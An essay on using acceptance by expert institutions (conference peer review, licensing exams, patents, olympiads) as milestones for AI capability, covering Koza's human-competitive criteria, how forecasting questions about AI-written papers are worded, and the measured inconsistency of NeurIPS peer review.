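# Acceptance by expert institutions as a milestone for AI capability

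## What expert institutions certify and why forecasters use them

People who forecast AI progress need events that clearly either happen or do not, and they often choose the acceptance of an AI system or its work by a body of experts. Examples include a journal accepting a paper that a model wrote, a model reaching the pass mark on a medical licensing examination or a gold-medal score in a contest for people, and an office granting a patent on an invention that software found. The bodies behind these events are gatekeeping institutions, whose experts decide what or whom to admit. Such an event becomes a milestone when someone picks it in advance as a sign that AI has reached a certain ability.

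The experts at each institution examine some things and take others on trust, and a forecaster who relies on their verdict inherits both.

### The four kinds of institution

Scientific journals and conferences decide which papers to accept by peer review, in which researchers from the same field read a manuscript and advise an editor or chair. They assess whether the question matters, whether the evidence supports the claims and whether anything in the paper is new. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ask reviewers to judge whether a paper adds to what the field knows and is useful enough to other researchers to be accepted (ICLR, 2025). Reviewers mostly trust that the experiments happened as described. Acceptance therefore certifies that a paper deserves other researchers' attention, but not that it is correct.

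A licensing board decides who may practise medicine, law or another regulated profession. It usually tests candidates on a broad sample of professional knowledge applied to short written cases, and they need only reach the pass mark. Boards commonly also require a degree from an approved school and, in medicine, a period of supervised practice. The examiners rely on the schools and supervisors to cover skills that a written exam cannot test, such as talking to a frightened patient or knowing when to call a colleague. A licence certifies the minimum competence needed to practise safely, so it is a prediction about how the holder will behave at work.

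Patent examiners compare an application with the prior art, meaning everything already public. They ask whether the invention is new, whether a skilled person in the field would have found it obvious, whether it has a use, and whether the description would let such a person make it. They do not build the invention, and they normally accept that it works unless the applicant's account is implausible on its face. They also normally accept the applicant's word on who invented it. Press releases tend to treat a grant as a prize for quality, but it is a legal right to exclude others for a limited time, and a court can later strike it down.

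Competition juries judge how contestants perform in a particular event. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, school pupils work on six problems over two days, and markers score each solution out of seven. Juries take less on trust than the other gatekeepers do, because contestants do nearly all the assessed work in the room, under rules that fix the time and the tools. A medal certifies how a contestant scored on that year's problems relative to that year's field. Universities treat it as a sign of mathematical talent, which the medal itself does not certify.

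### How a conference reviews a paper

Much AI research appears at conferences rather than in journals, and conference review is the most elaborate of these procedures. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, describes every step of review for its main track (the selective programme) in a handbook for authors, reviewers and chairs.

Authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine content pages, plus references, appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. The organisers can reject it without review, known as desk rejection, if it exceeds the page limit or reveals who wrote it. Language models and agents cannot be authors because an author must take responsibility for the work, so the submission must name a person as author even if an AI system did the research.

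Reviewers bid for papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers while screening out conflicts of interest, such as a shared employer or a joint article in the past three years. NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers from May 29 to June 25 to write their reviews for its evaluations and datasets track, which shares its timetable with the main track. The review is double-blind: authors do not know their reviewers, and reviewers must not try to identify the authors. Reviewers may still learn who wrote a paper, because authors may post a signed copy online beforehand, and a reviewer who comes across it by accident may continue reviewing.

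Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 5 means the reviewer checked the mathematics and other details carefully. A 3 means the reviewer is "fairly confident", but that such details "were not carefully checked". Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material or run the submitted code. A panel could therefore recommend acceptance with every member fairly confident, even though none of them had gone through a proof.

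Next, the reviews go to the area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews for a batch of papers and writes a summary judgement called the meta-review. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which chairs write an early meta-review before the authors reply. The most common kind lists the concerns that will decide whether the paper is accepted, such as a missing baseline or a possibly incorrect proof, so that authors need not worry about the rest. Authors then get up to 10,000 characters to answer each review. They may report new results but may not revise the paper. Reviewers and the chair then discuss the paper for a week with the authors and a week without them. At ICLR, authors may revise the paper, and area chairs can call a video meeting about borderline cases.

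The area chair recommends a decision and discusses it with a senior area chair, who supervises about ten area chairs and takes the proposed decisions to the program chairs running the conference. No formula determines the decision from the reviewers' scores. Area chairs rarely overrule unanimous reviewers, and one who wants to must write a justification as thorough as a full review. When reviewers disagree, the decision depends heavily on the area chair's judgement. The organisers tell area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program".

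A few outcomes have nothing to do with the paper. NeurIPS may reject a submission because one of its authors was grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work, and may revoke an acceptance because no author came to present. These cases are presumably rare, but they make acceptance a less reliable measure of quality.

### Why forecasters like such events

Expert institutions appeal to forecasters partly because their judges do not work for the company that built the AI system. Even an honest company can write a test that suits its own model, but it has no such control over a journal's referees or an olympiad jury. Peer reviewers also often do not know whose work they are judging, so they cannot favor it because an AI produced it or mark it down because they distrust machines. Patent examiners, however, know who the applicant is.

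These institutions also provide a human standard for comparison. A score of 71 per cent on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI systems) means little until someone has measured how well people do on it. The pass mark on a bar examination is easier to interpret because people have long taken the exam, and the public knows roughly what sort of person passes. The verdict is also usually public and dated, which helps forecasters write questions about it, though the wording still needs care.

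Leaked answers can also inflate benchmark scores. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may reproduce an answer from its training data. A good score then overstates how well the model can solve new problems. Expert institutions are less vulnerable to this, though to varying degrees. Olympiad organisers set new problems each year, a patentable invention must be new by definition, and a research paper has no answer key to leak. Licensing examinations are the most vulnerable of these, since boards often reuse questions and candidates buy practice books full of similar ones.

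### Koza's criteria and the Humies

The idea of letting outside institutions judge machine results is older than language models. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, worked on genetic programming, a method that starts with random computer programs, keeps those that do best at a task, and recombines and mutates them over many generations. His *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* (2003) criticizes AI researchers for tending to prove their methods on "contrived toy problems" that nobody outside their own circle cared about. Koza proposed eight criteria, which go back at least to a 1999 book he wrote with three colleagues, and a result that meets any one of them is "human-competitive". The criteria include patents, peer-reviewed publication and regulated competitions. They omit licensing, which makes sense for a method that produces circuits and algorithms.

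Koza wanted the criteria to be independent of AI research, so that a result could not qualify merely because AI specialists found it interesting. This is stricter than requiring reviewers to be independent of the laboratory that built the system. When a machine-learning conference accepts a paper that an AI system wrote about machine learning, the reviewers are outside the laboratory but belong to the field whose methods are being tested.

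In 2003 Koza counted 36 human-competitive results from genetic programming. By 2010 the count had reached at least 76, in fields from antenna design to software repair (Koza 2010, *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*). The criteria also became the rules of the Human-Competitive Awards, or "Humies", which the annual conference on genetic and evolutionary computation has hosted since 2004. Koza provided the prize money (Langdon 2018, *Human-Competitive Awards 2018*). Entrants must already have a refereed publication, and a panel of judges picks the winners.

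The Humies' organisers cut the eight criteria to four for the 2026 competition. Both lists are in their *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, a running record of the prizes. The middle column of the table below comes from *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014), which counts how many of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 met each criterion. Most winners met several.

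| Criterion until 2025 | Winners meeting it, 2004–2013 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Invention patented in the past, improvement on one, or new patentable invention | 10 | New patentable invention only |
| B. Equal to or better than a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new | 20 | Gone |
| C. Equal to or better than an entry in an archive kept by an international expert panel | 8 | Gone |
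| D. Publishable in its own right as a new scientific result | 29 | Published as a new result in a peer-reviewed journal |
| E. Equal to or better than the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | 25 | Better than the latest human solution, on a problem of indisputable difficulty |
| F. Equal to or better than a past achievement in its field | 25 | Gone |
| G. Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 | Merged with E |
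| H. Holds its own in, or wins, a regulated competition with human contestants | 9 | Wins it |

The list no longer includes the words "equal to". Under the Humies (2025) call for entries, a result could still prove its significance if it "replicates or improves upon" published work. The current Humies call accepts only improvements. Some of Koza's own examples would therefore fall short now, including the rediscovery of an electrical filter patented in 1917. Koza also listed a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot football tournament.

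The organisers gave no reason for the change in the call, but there is a good one. A genetic-programming run that begins with random programs has to discover a 1917 filter to produce it, whereas a language model may reproduce the filter from its training data. Matching an old result is therefore weak evidence that a system built on a language model can do more than recall it. Such systems have reached the Humies, where an evolutionary algorithm built on a large language model won the silver award in 2025.

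The new list is stricter only in places. Criterion E used to require a problem with a series of increasingly better human solutions, and its successor also accepts problems that nobody had solved. The patent criterion still requires only that a result "would qualify" as patentable, so an entrant can meet it without any patent office having examined the invention, and the judges have to guess what an examiner would decide. The publication criterion is now stricter, and much current AI research would not meet it, because a conference paper is enough to enter the competition but does not count as a journal publication.

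### What a pass implies for a person

Koza introduced the criteria with a remark by Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers-playing program. In 1983 Samuel described the aim of the field as getting machines to show behaviour which, "if done by humans, would be assumed to involve the use of intelligence". The weakness of this description is that we make that assumption about humans because we know a good deal about them, and it does not automatically carry over to machines.

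The 2018 Humies gold award went to a device that patients with Parkinson's disease wear at home, which records their involuntary movements so that doctors can adjust the drug dose. It grades the movements with a model produced by genetic programming. The device was approved for clinical use in Europe, and Langdon reported that three British hospitals and one in China were using it. A person who could grade those movements as well would almost certainly be a neurologist or something close, able to take a history, notice a second illness and explain the dose to the family, whereas the model only grades movements. The system was so obviously narrow that nobody was tempted to assume it had those other skills. The temptation is much stronger with a language model that converses fluently about medicine.

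All four institutions developed their methods of assessment for people, whose abilities tend to occur together, so they could test a small part of what they cared about and infer the rest. The years of study that prepare a candidate for a medical examination also put her in front of patients, and the patience needed to write a publishable paper also helps in running a laboratory.

A likelihood ratio makes the point exact. It is the number of times more probable a pass is if the candidate has some ability than if the candidate lacks it:

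$$LR = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no ability})}$$

A written paper tests clinical judgement poorly, but a pass can still be good evidence of it in human candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of human candidates with sound clinical judgement pass, and 15 per cent of those without it do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate has good judgement by six. Now suppose that AI systems without such judgement pass the same paper, at the same pass mark, 85 per cent of the time because they have absorbed the textbooks, while those with it pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, which gives a hospital almost no evidence of judgement, though it is still good evidence that the system can answer examination questions.

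What a forecaster can infer from expert acceptance depends on what the experts judged. Referees and patent examiners judge a product, and a correct theorem or a working valve is worth the same whoever made it. A forecaster who asks only whether AI can produce such things doesn't need to infer anything about hidden abilities. That inference is needed to conclude that AI can do a researcher's job, which includes choosing the problem and knowing when to abandon it. A licence requires an inference from the start, because it is a prediction about conduct in situations that the examination did not cover.

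A serious reply is that abilities also occur together in AI systems. Training that improves a general-purpose model at one intellectual task often improves it at others, so a pass by such a model is better evidence of wider ability than a pass by a program built for the test. That seems right, but the abilities that occur together in AI systems need not be the ones that occur together in humans, so the boards' long experience with human candidates doesn't show which ones to expect. Someone has to measure how often AI systems that pass can also do the things the examiners didn't test.

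## Wording a milestone so that its outcome can be judged

People have to agree that an AI has passed a milestone before they can judge what the pass shows, and that agreement depends on wording chosen months or years earlier. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether a forecasting question about an "ai created song" covered a song that people composed and an AI sang, or one whose lyrics an AI drafted and people rewrote. The reader's probability estimate ranged from 80 per cent down to 5 per cent depending on the answer. Questions about AI-written papers are even more ambiguous. People who run forecasting sites and bets have already tried many versions of resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened.

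### The venue and the moment that counts

*The Calls We Got Right*, from the annual State of AI Report, counts as correct the report's prediction that an AI-generated paper would get into "a major ML conference or workshop". Its evidence is a paper by the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The paper cleared the review threshold at an ICLR workshop, and Sakana then withdrew it, as it had agreed to do beforehand. Without the words "or workshop", the prediction would have been a miss. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Sakana thought none of its three entries good enough for the ICLR main track, and puts acceptance rates at 60 to 70 per cent for workshops and 20 to 30 per cent for main conferences.

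A milestone can still reasonably name a workshop if the forecaster wants an early sign, and workshop organisers may be more willing to host an experiment. Naming the main track is better if the verdict needs to carry weight.

A milestone can specify one journal, a list of journals, or a cutoff in a ranking. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, a question on a site that pools many people's forecasts, names only the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in its field. That leaves no doubt about the venue, but one journal may turn down a good paper for reasons of taste or space. A list reduces that risk. Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write an original article*, a market on a site where people bet play money, names 26 philosophy journals from a survey-based ranking by the philosopher Brian Leiter. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written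 paper first get published* (2022) uses the top 50 journals in the SCImago ranking, which is based on citations. This saves drawing up a list, but the ranking changes every year, and journals that mainly publish reviews do well in it.

Vaguer wording makes the outcome harder to judge. The creator of Manifold's *Will a Large Language Model be listed as an author* required a "reputable venue" and reserved the right to decide which venues were reputable. The creator of Manifold's *Will a published research paper be revealed to have been written* instead excluded journals that charge for publication. A trader then proposed a paper in *PLOS Digital Health* and described the journal as free to publish in, but it charges a fee, as many respectable open-access journals do. Another trader objected that many journals that don't charge would still publish a poor AI-written paper.

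The next choice is whether to count acceptance, publication or a later result. The philosophy market requires only acceptance, which still counts if the journal withdraws the paper on learning that an AI wrote it. That is sensible, because such a withdrawal gives no new information about the paper's quality, but the criteria should treat a withdrawal over invented data differently because it does. Publication takes longer but leaves a better record. For every paper it accepts in 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference like NeurIPS and ICLR, will publish the version first submitted, the reviews and the discussion, so anyone judging a milestone can see what the reviewers saw. Manifold's *Will a paper solely authored by an AI research agent* (2024) also required the paper to have at least 100 citations by the end of 2025. Traders gave it 5 per cent, which is unsurprising because citations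 take years to build up.

Requiring publication can also make a milestone lag far behind the ability it is meant to track. Another Metaculus question asks when an AI system "operating independently" will settle one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median forecast was March 2034. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the community around Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, has verified the proof. A mechanical check is stronger evidence of correctness than a referee's reading, but under this wording the proof would not count until a journal published it. Even then, forecasters could dispute whether an AI with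 a human co-author had operated independently.

The dates in a milestone need the same care. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on events with real money, ran a market called *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025). It covered papers published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR before January 1, 2026, but it opened in mid-June 2025, after all three conferences had closed submissions for that year. Traders were therefore betting on papers that had already been submitted with their authors listed. The market resolved No, which is not evidence about what AI systems could do by December.

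### Human help, selection and attempts

Kalshi's terms put no limit on human help. A paper written by people would have counted if they had listed a chatbot as an author and the conference had allowed it. By contrast, the philosophy market forbids any help with content, research or prose, including the choice of topic. Traders asked how an AI could write anything if nobody was allowed to tell it what to write. The market's creator replied that people could tell it to write a paper that met the criteria. This is the strictest workable rule, and it suits a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can find its own questions.

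Other writers have tried to measure how much people helped. One Manifold market required a paper "more than 90% written by an AI", or wide reports that an AI had written it. Counting words is a poor measure, since a person may supply the idea and the experiments while a model writes all the prose. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* uses a better test, whether the person's whole contribution could fit into fewer than ten short instructions. Its terms also exclude work in which people made substantive intellectual decisions at each step, even if the agent did 80 per cent of the typing. But a single short instruction can contain the idea that makes the paper work, so it is safer to limit the content of instructions than their number.

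People can also help a system without writing to it. The AI Scientist-v2 formed its own hypothesis, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript, but according to The Decoder, people provided the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit. Picking papers takes skill, so a referee's acceptance reflects both the system and the people who chose the paper. That may not matter to a forecaster interested in what a laboratory can achieve with its tools, but one interested in the system alone should let the system choose the submissions or select them at random.

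The choice of subject also matters, because current systems are better at some subjects than others. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* in August 2026 that he had once imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He said this was "definitely not true" and that the best work of current models covered a small sliver of what mathematicians do. If the developer may pick the subject afterwards, it will pick one from that sliver.

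The wording should also specify how many attempts the system may make. In the philosophy market, the system may try as often as it likes, provided it follows ordinary rules such as not having two papers under review at one journal. One argument for allowing this is that human researchers also resubmit rejected work until some journal takes it. But editors and referees make mistakes, so a system that submits enough weak papers will eventually have one accepted. The public usually hears about the acceptance but not the earlier rejections.

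One alternative is to limit the cost. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the company Mechanize, bet Litt that by March 2030 AI would be able to produce number-theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals*. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, allowed $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed mathematical guidance. A trader asked whether one success among a few thousand runs would be enough, or whether the expected cost of a success had to stay under the limit. Another trader thought the limit applied to the expected cost, which is the more useful reading because it includes the cost of failed runs. Litt said he understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, though he would expect an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis to count by itself.

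### Whether the judges know

The philosophy market requires that neither the reviewers nor the editor know that an AI wrote the paper. Metaculus' *First curated AI-written LessWrong post* similarly requires the web forum's moderators to have picked out the post before anyone revealed its origin. Blinding keeps prejudice out of the verdict and avoids rules that bar AI work whatever its merits. For example, NeurIPS requires submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially human-written, so a rejection there may reflect the rule alone.

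Blinding reviewers to AI authorship requires concealment, but research communities are moving towards openness. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed statements of how authors used AI. In his own statement, he names the model he used to check facts and find half-remembered words, and says he wrote all the text himself. One bettor in the philosophy market pointed out that, if journals refuse AI submissions, an academic would have to pose as the author and then confess, at some risk to their career. The solution is to tell the organisers but not the reviewers, and Sakana obtained the workshop organisers' consent. This limits a milestone to venues whose organisers will agree.

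### Whether the AI must be a named author

If a milestone requires the AI to be listed as an author, anyone can check the outcome in a minute, without arguing over how much people helped. The condition also measures whether scholarly institutions treat AI systems as members, which some forecasters care about. But it is close to useless as a sign of ability, because the rules keep AI off the author line however good the work is.

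NeurIPS accepts only human authors and may investigate breaches and revoke publication, according to *NeurIPS LLM policy on authorship and disclosure* (2026), a research note on the conference's 2025 rules. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires that the author list include everyone who contributed significantly and no one else, that it be fixed at the abstract deadline, and that every co-author approve the final manuscript. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which shares the NeurIPS reasoning about responsibility and adds that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) makes the argument about responsibility a moral one and applies it even to agents that can do research independently.

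The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that authors should not assign them to automated systems. By August more than 3,360 people had signed it, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). Companies have followed their own practices. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the paper names only "OpenAI" as author because the company regarded the result as the work of the whole organisation. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced its own disproof, with Claude as an author. A question about whether an AI had been named as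 an author would have counted only Anthropic's result, although both companies' models had disproved the conjecture.

It is sometimes unclear whether a paper has an AI author. For example, OpenAI's Kevin Weil is listed as an author on a physics preprint from February 2026, but *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes him as standing in for ChatGPT.

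The Metaculus version of Kalshi's question runs to the end of 2027, and its history shows how hard it is to read a forecast whose wording mixes ability with rules. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* stood at 80 per cent in September 2025, 72 per cent in October and 63 per cent in June 2026, while AI systems were getting much better at research. The obvious explanation is that forecasters had noticed the rules. But a question with a deadline also loses probability simply because time passes. Seven meetings of the three conferences remained in September 2025 and five in June 2026. If all seven were equally likely to produce the first AI author, 80 per cent overall means about 21 per cent for each, since

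$$1-(1-0.205)^7 \approx 0.80 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.205)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

So the passing of two meetings would have lowered the forecast to about 68 per cent without any change of mind, which accounts for 12 points of the 17-point drop. ICML 2026 has passed since then, and if it too had no AI author, the same arithmetic lowers June's 63 per cent to about 55.

The effect of the rules appears instead in the rise that did not happen. Between August 2025 and June 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for an AI-written paper in a top-50 journal from September 2028 to November 2027. Between January 2025 and June 2026, they also moved their median date on the *Annals* question from May 2030 to December 2028, even though that question requires a computer to be listed as an author. This is evidence against the rules alone driving the forecasts. Perhaps forecasters expect journals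 to relax their rules eventually, which would raise the forecast on an open-ended question more than on one that closes in a year or two.

These estimates come from few forecasters, though. The top-50 estimate slipped by nearly three months within days, as the number of forecasters went from 23 to 24. It is also odd that the probability on one question stood as high as 63 per cent despite such explicit conference rules. Some forecasters presumably expect a conference to relent, and others may be reading "author" as "writer".

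### Who decides disputes

Kalshi takes the answer from the conferences and bars their employees from trading. This works because author lines are public. Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims* (2024) resolves when the newspaper itself acknowledges that an article is entirely AI-written. Nobody has to investigate, but an institution that prefers not to disclose this can leave the question unresolved for years. The State of AI Report's writers grade their own predictions. Their published record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses suggests they are not very lenient, but readers still have to trust them on borderline cases.

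When criteria require judgement, the person judging often has a stake in the outcome. Litt was both a party to his bet and its only judge. He had offered Besiroglu three-to-one odds, so a ruling for Besiroglu would cost him $750 and the opposite ruling would win him $250. He generously said he would give Besiroglu the win in unclear cases, but the terms themselves were loose. By February 2026, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he was describing the standard as that of the best few papers of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts, which is close to the original terms but not the same. He had also wondered how to rule if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others. Something like that came about, and in August 2026 he conceded, while saying that the event itself "still has not happened". His concession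 was therefore based on a forecast and does not show that the milestone was reached.

Other market creators have tried to keep their own bets from influencing the verdict. The creator of the market on autonomous research has $1,000 at stake and leaves the verdict to three judges, but has named only one. In Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, the creator promised to ask the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had made the prediction, whether it had come true. If Ngo declined, the creator would decide, after selling any stake if the market still showed real disagreement. The philosophy market's creator uses a simpler safeguard and does not bet in it.

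### A milestone written out

The following milestone is for a forecaster who wants to know whether an AI system can do publishable machine-learning research without human direction.

*By December 31, 2028, the main track of one year's NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR accepts at least three of ten papers that a single AI system has produced, under these conditions:*

1. *Venue.* Only the main track counts. Workshops, position papers and other tracks do not.
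2. *Moment.* The acceptance notice counts. It still counts if the conference later withdraws the paper because an AI wrote it. It stops counting if, within six months, the conference finds plagiarism, invented results or an error that destroys the main claim.
3. *Help.* People may give the system one instruction naming the conference and a broad subject area, and may supply computers, data and formatting. They may not suggest a question, a method or a correction. The system writes its own replies to reviewers.
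4. *Selection.* The system chooses the ten papers. People may withdraw any of them, but a withdrawn paper counts as a rejection.
5. *Attempts.* The developer registers all ten papers with the arbiters before the deadline, and may make one such attempt at each conference.
6. *Blinding.* The program chairs know about the experiment and consent to it. Reviewers and area chairs do not know which papers are part of it.
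7. *Author line.* People sign the papers as the conference requires. Their names have no bearing on the outcome.
8. *Disputes.* Three arbiters, named before the first submission, read the system's complete logs and decide by majority within 90 days of the acceptance notices. They have no bet on the result and no tie to the developer. If the logs leave a condition in doubt, it is unmet.

Three in ten is at the upper end of the usual acceptance rate, so the milestone requires ordinary competence. Condition 4 includes the right to withdraw a paper because NeurIPS holds human authors fully responsible for the content, and nobody should have to sign a paper they believe is wrong.

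Condition 6 is the most likely to fail for reasons unrelated to AI, since a conference may refuse. The forecaster would then have to recruit judges directly. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes one such study, in which researchers who had spent months on two papers graded five attempts by AI agents at the same questions. Such judges know the subject better than most referees, but there are few of them. Twelve of the study's coauthors also recorded predictions beforehand, a practice worth copying. Their median estimate of the chance that any attempt would earn a weak accept or better was 30 per cent.

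No past event can satisfy the registration rule, but the other conditions still distinguish past cases from one another. The AI Scientist's workshop paper fails the conditions on venue, selection by people and numbers, since one of three entries succeeded. It would have met the condition on the moment of acceptance, even though Sakana withdrew it.

A harder case is a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. A trader on Besiroglu's market cited the paper in 2025, after ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted it for its main proceedings. ACL is not on the list, but if it were, the paper would meet the first two conditions. The arbiters would then need the logs to learn how many papers Intology had tried and who had picked this one. Without those logs, the answer would be No, even though the system may have had the ability.

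OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture also gets a No, because it is a single result in mathematics and OpenAI announced it without submitting it to any of these reviewers. The verdict is uninformative here. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would recommend the proof for the *Annals*, which is far higher praise than acceptance at a conference. A forecaster who cares about mathematical ability should write a separate milestone, such as a mechanically checked proof of a problem named in advance.

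## Allowing for chance and repeated attempts

How easily a weak system can pass by luck depends on the institution. Before drawing conclusions from a pass, a forecaster should therefore estimate how often the institution accepts entries that fall short of its standard (false acceptance) and how often it rejects entries that meet it (false rejection). Peer review is the best place to start because researchers have tested it, both by sending the same papers to two separate committees and by submitting papers they knew to be worthless.

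### Two committees, the same papers

In a 2014 experiment, the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the conference's reviewers at random into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. The committees judged these papers independently, authors responded to both sets of reviews, and a paper was accepted if either committee would have accepted it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed both reviews and that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them.

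The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment at a conference more than five times the size. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, describe two changes. The chairs made a new random split of reviewers for every paper, and they told no reviewer or area chair about the duplicates. In 2014, the area chairs had known which papers were in the experiment.

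| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of one committee's rejections that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

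Most submissions fail, so two committees can agree on many papers just by rejecting most of what they see. Their disagreement on about a quarter of papers is therefore less revealing than what happened to the accepted ones. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. The 2014 figure is uncertain because each committee accepted only about 40 of the duplicated papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38 and 62 per cent of the papers the first had accepted. The larger 2021 sample gave almost the same result, so half is a reasonable working figure for NeurIPS.

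Two committees can split on a paper without either making a mistake. In 2021 the program chairs asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 split papers to explain the disagreement, and received answers about 99. In 48 per cent of the answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45 per cent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits arose because one committee spotted an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. After reading both sets of reviews, the program chairs judged that four papers accepted by one committee had fatal flaws. That count leaves out any flaw that both committees missed.

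The experiment's figures may also be distorted. Because one acceptance was enough, some authors wrote full replies to reviewers only for the copy with the better scores. This may be why duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate (22.7 per cent) than the rest (25.8 per cent).

Requiring a higher honour, such as being one of the few papers that a conference picks for a talk or a "spotlight", does not remove the noise. The two committees of 2021 chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for these honours, with only three in common. Chance alone would have produced about one shared paper, so selection is not pure luck, but missing out on it is very weak evidence about a paper's quality.

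Why do competent reviewers disagree so much? Cortes and Lawrence fitted a simple model to about 6,000 review scores:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers would share, $b_j$ is the reviewer's generosity, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. With generosity removed, the shared and personal parts varied by almost the same amount (variances of 1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion. In a simulated conference with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63 per cent of the papers the first had accepted, and each extra reviewer raised that figure by less than the one before.

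Simulations like this can estimate error rates at conferences that have never run an experiment, but they can make an institution's decisions look more consistent than they are. The 63 per cent is higher than either real experiment found. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that an accepted ICLR paper had a 75 per cent chance of getting in again in 2017 and 66 per cent in 2020. I would be wary of using those figures for NeurIPS-style calculations without checking them against a real experiment.

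*The Review Lottery* (2026) includes such a check. It uses ICLR data from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. Its 2021 simulation, with three reviewers per paper, gives about the same share of split decisions as that year's NeurIPS experiment.

Committees can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would agree perfectly and choose badly. For the same reason, the finding in *APRES* (2026) that AI reviewers agree with each other more than human committees do is weak evidence that they judge well. Cortes and Lawrence used citations seven years later as an outside measure of quality. Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, review scores had no detectable relation to citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the relation was weak but real (a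 correlation of 0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this is somewhat reassuring for forecasters, since a milestone depends mostly on referees keeping poor papers out.

### Papers that should have failed

Submitting papers known to be bad tests how well reviewers screen out bad work. The famous cases date from before language models could write a plausible paper, but they are still among the few where everyone knows the right verdict.

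In 2005 three graduate students at MIT released SCIgen, a program that uses a hand-written grammar to assemble random computer-science papers with graphs and citations. According to MIT's *SCIgen* page, they sent two of its papers to a conference called WMSCI, which accepted one and rejected the other. MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled scientific journals* reports that the conference accepted the paper as "non-reviewed", so the acceptance does not show that the paper fooled a referee.

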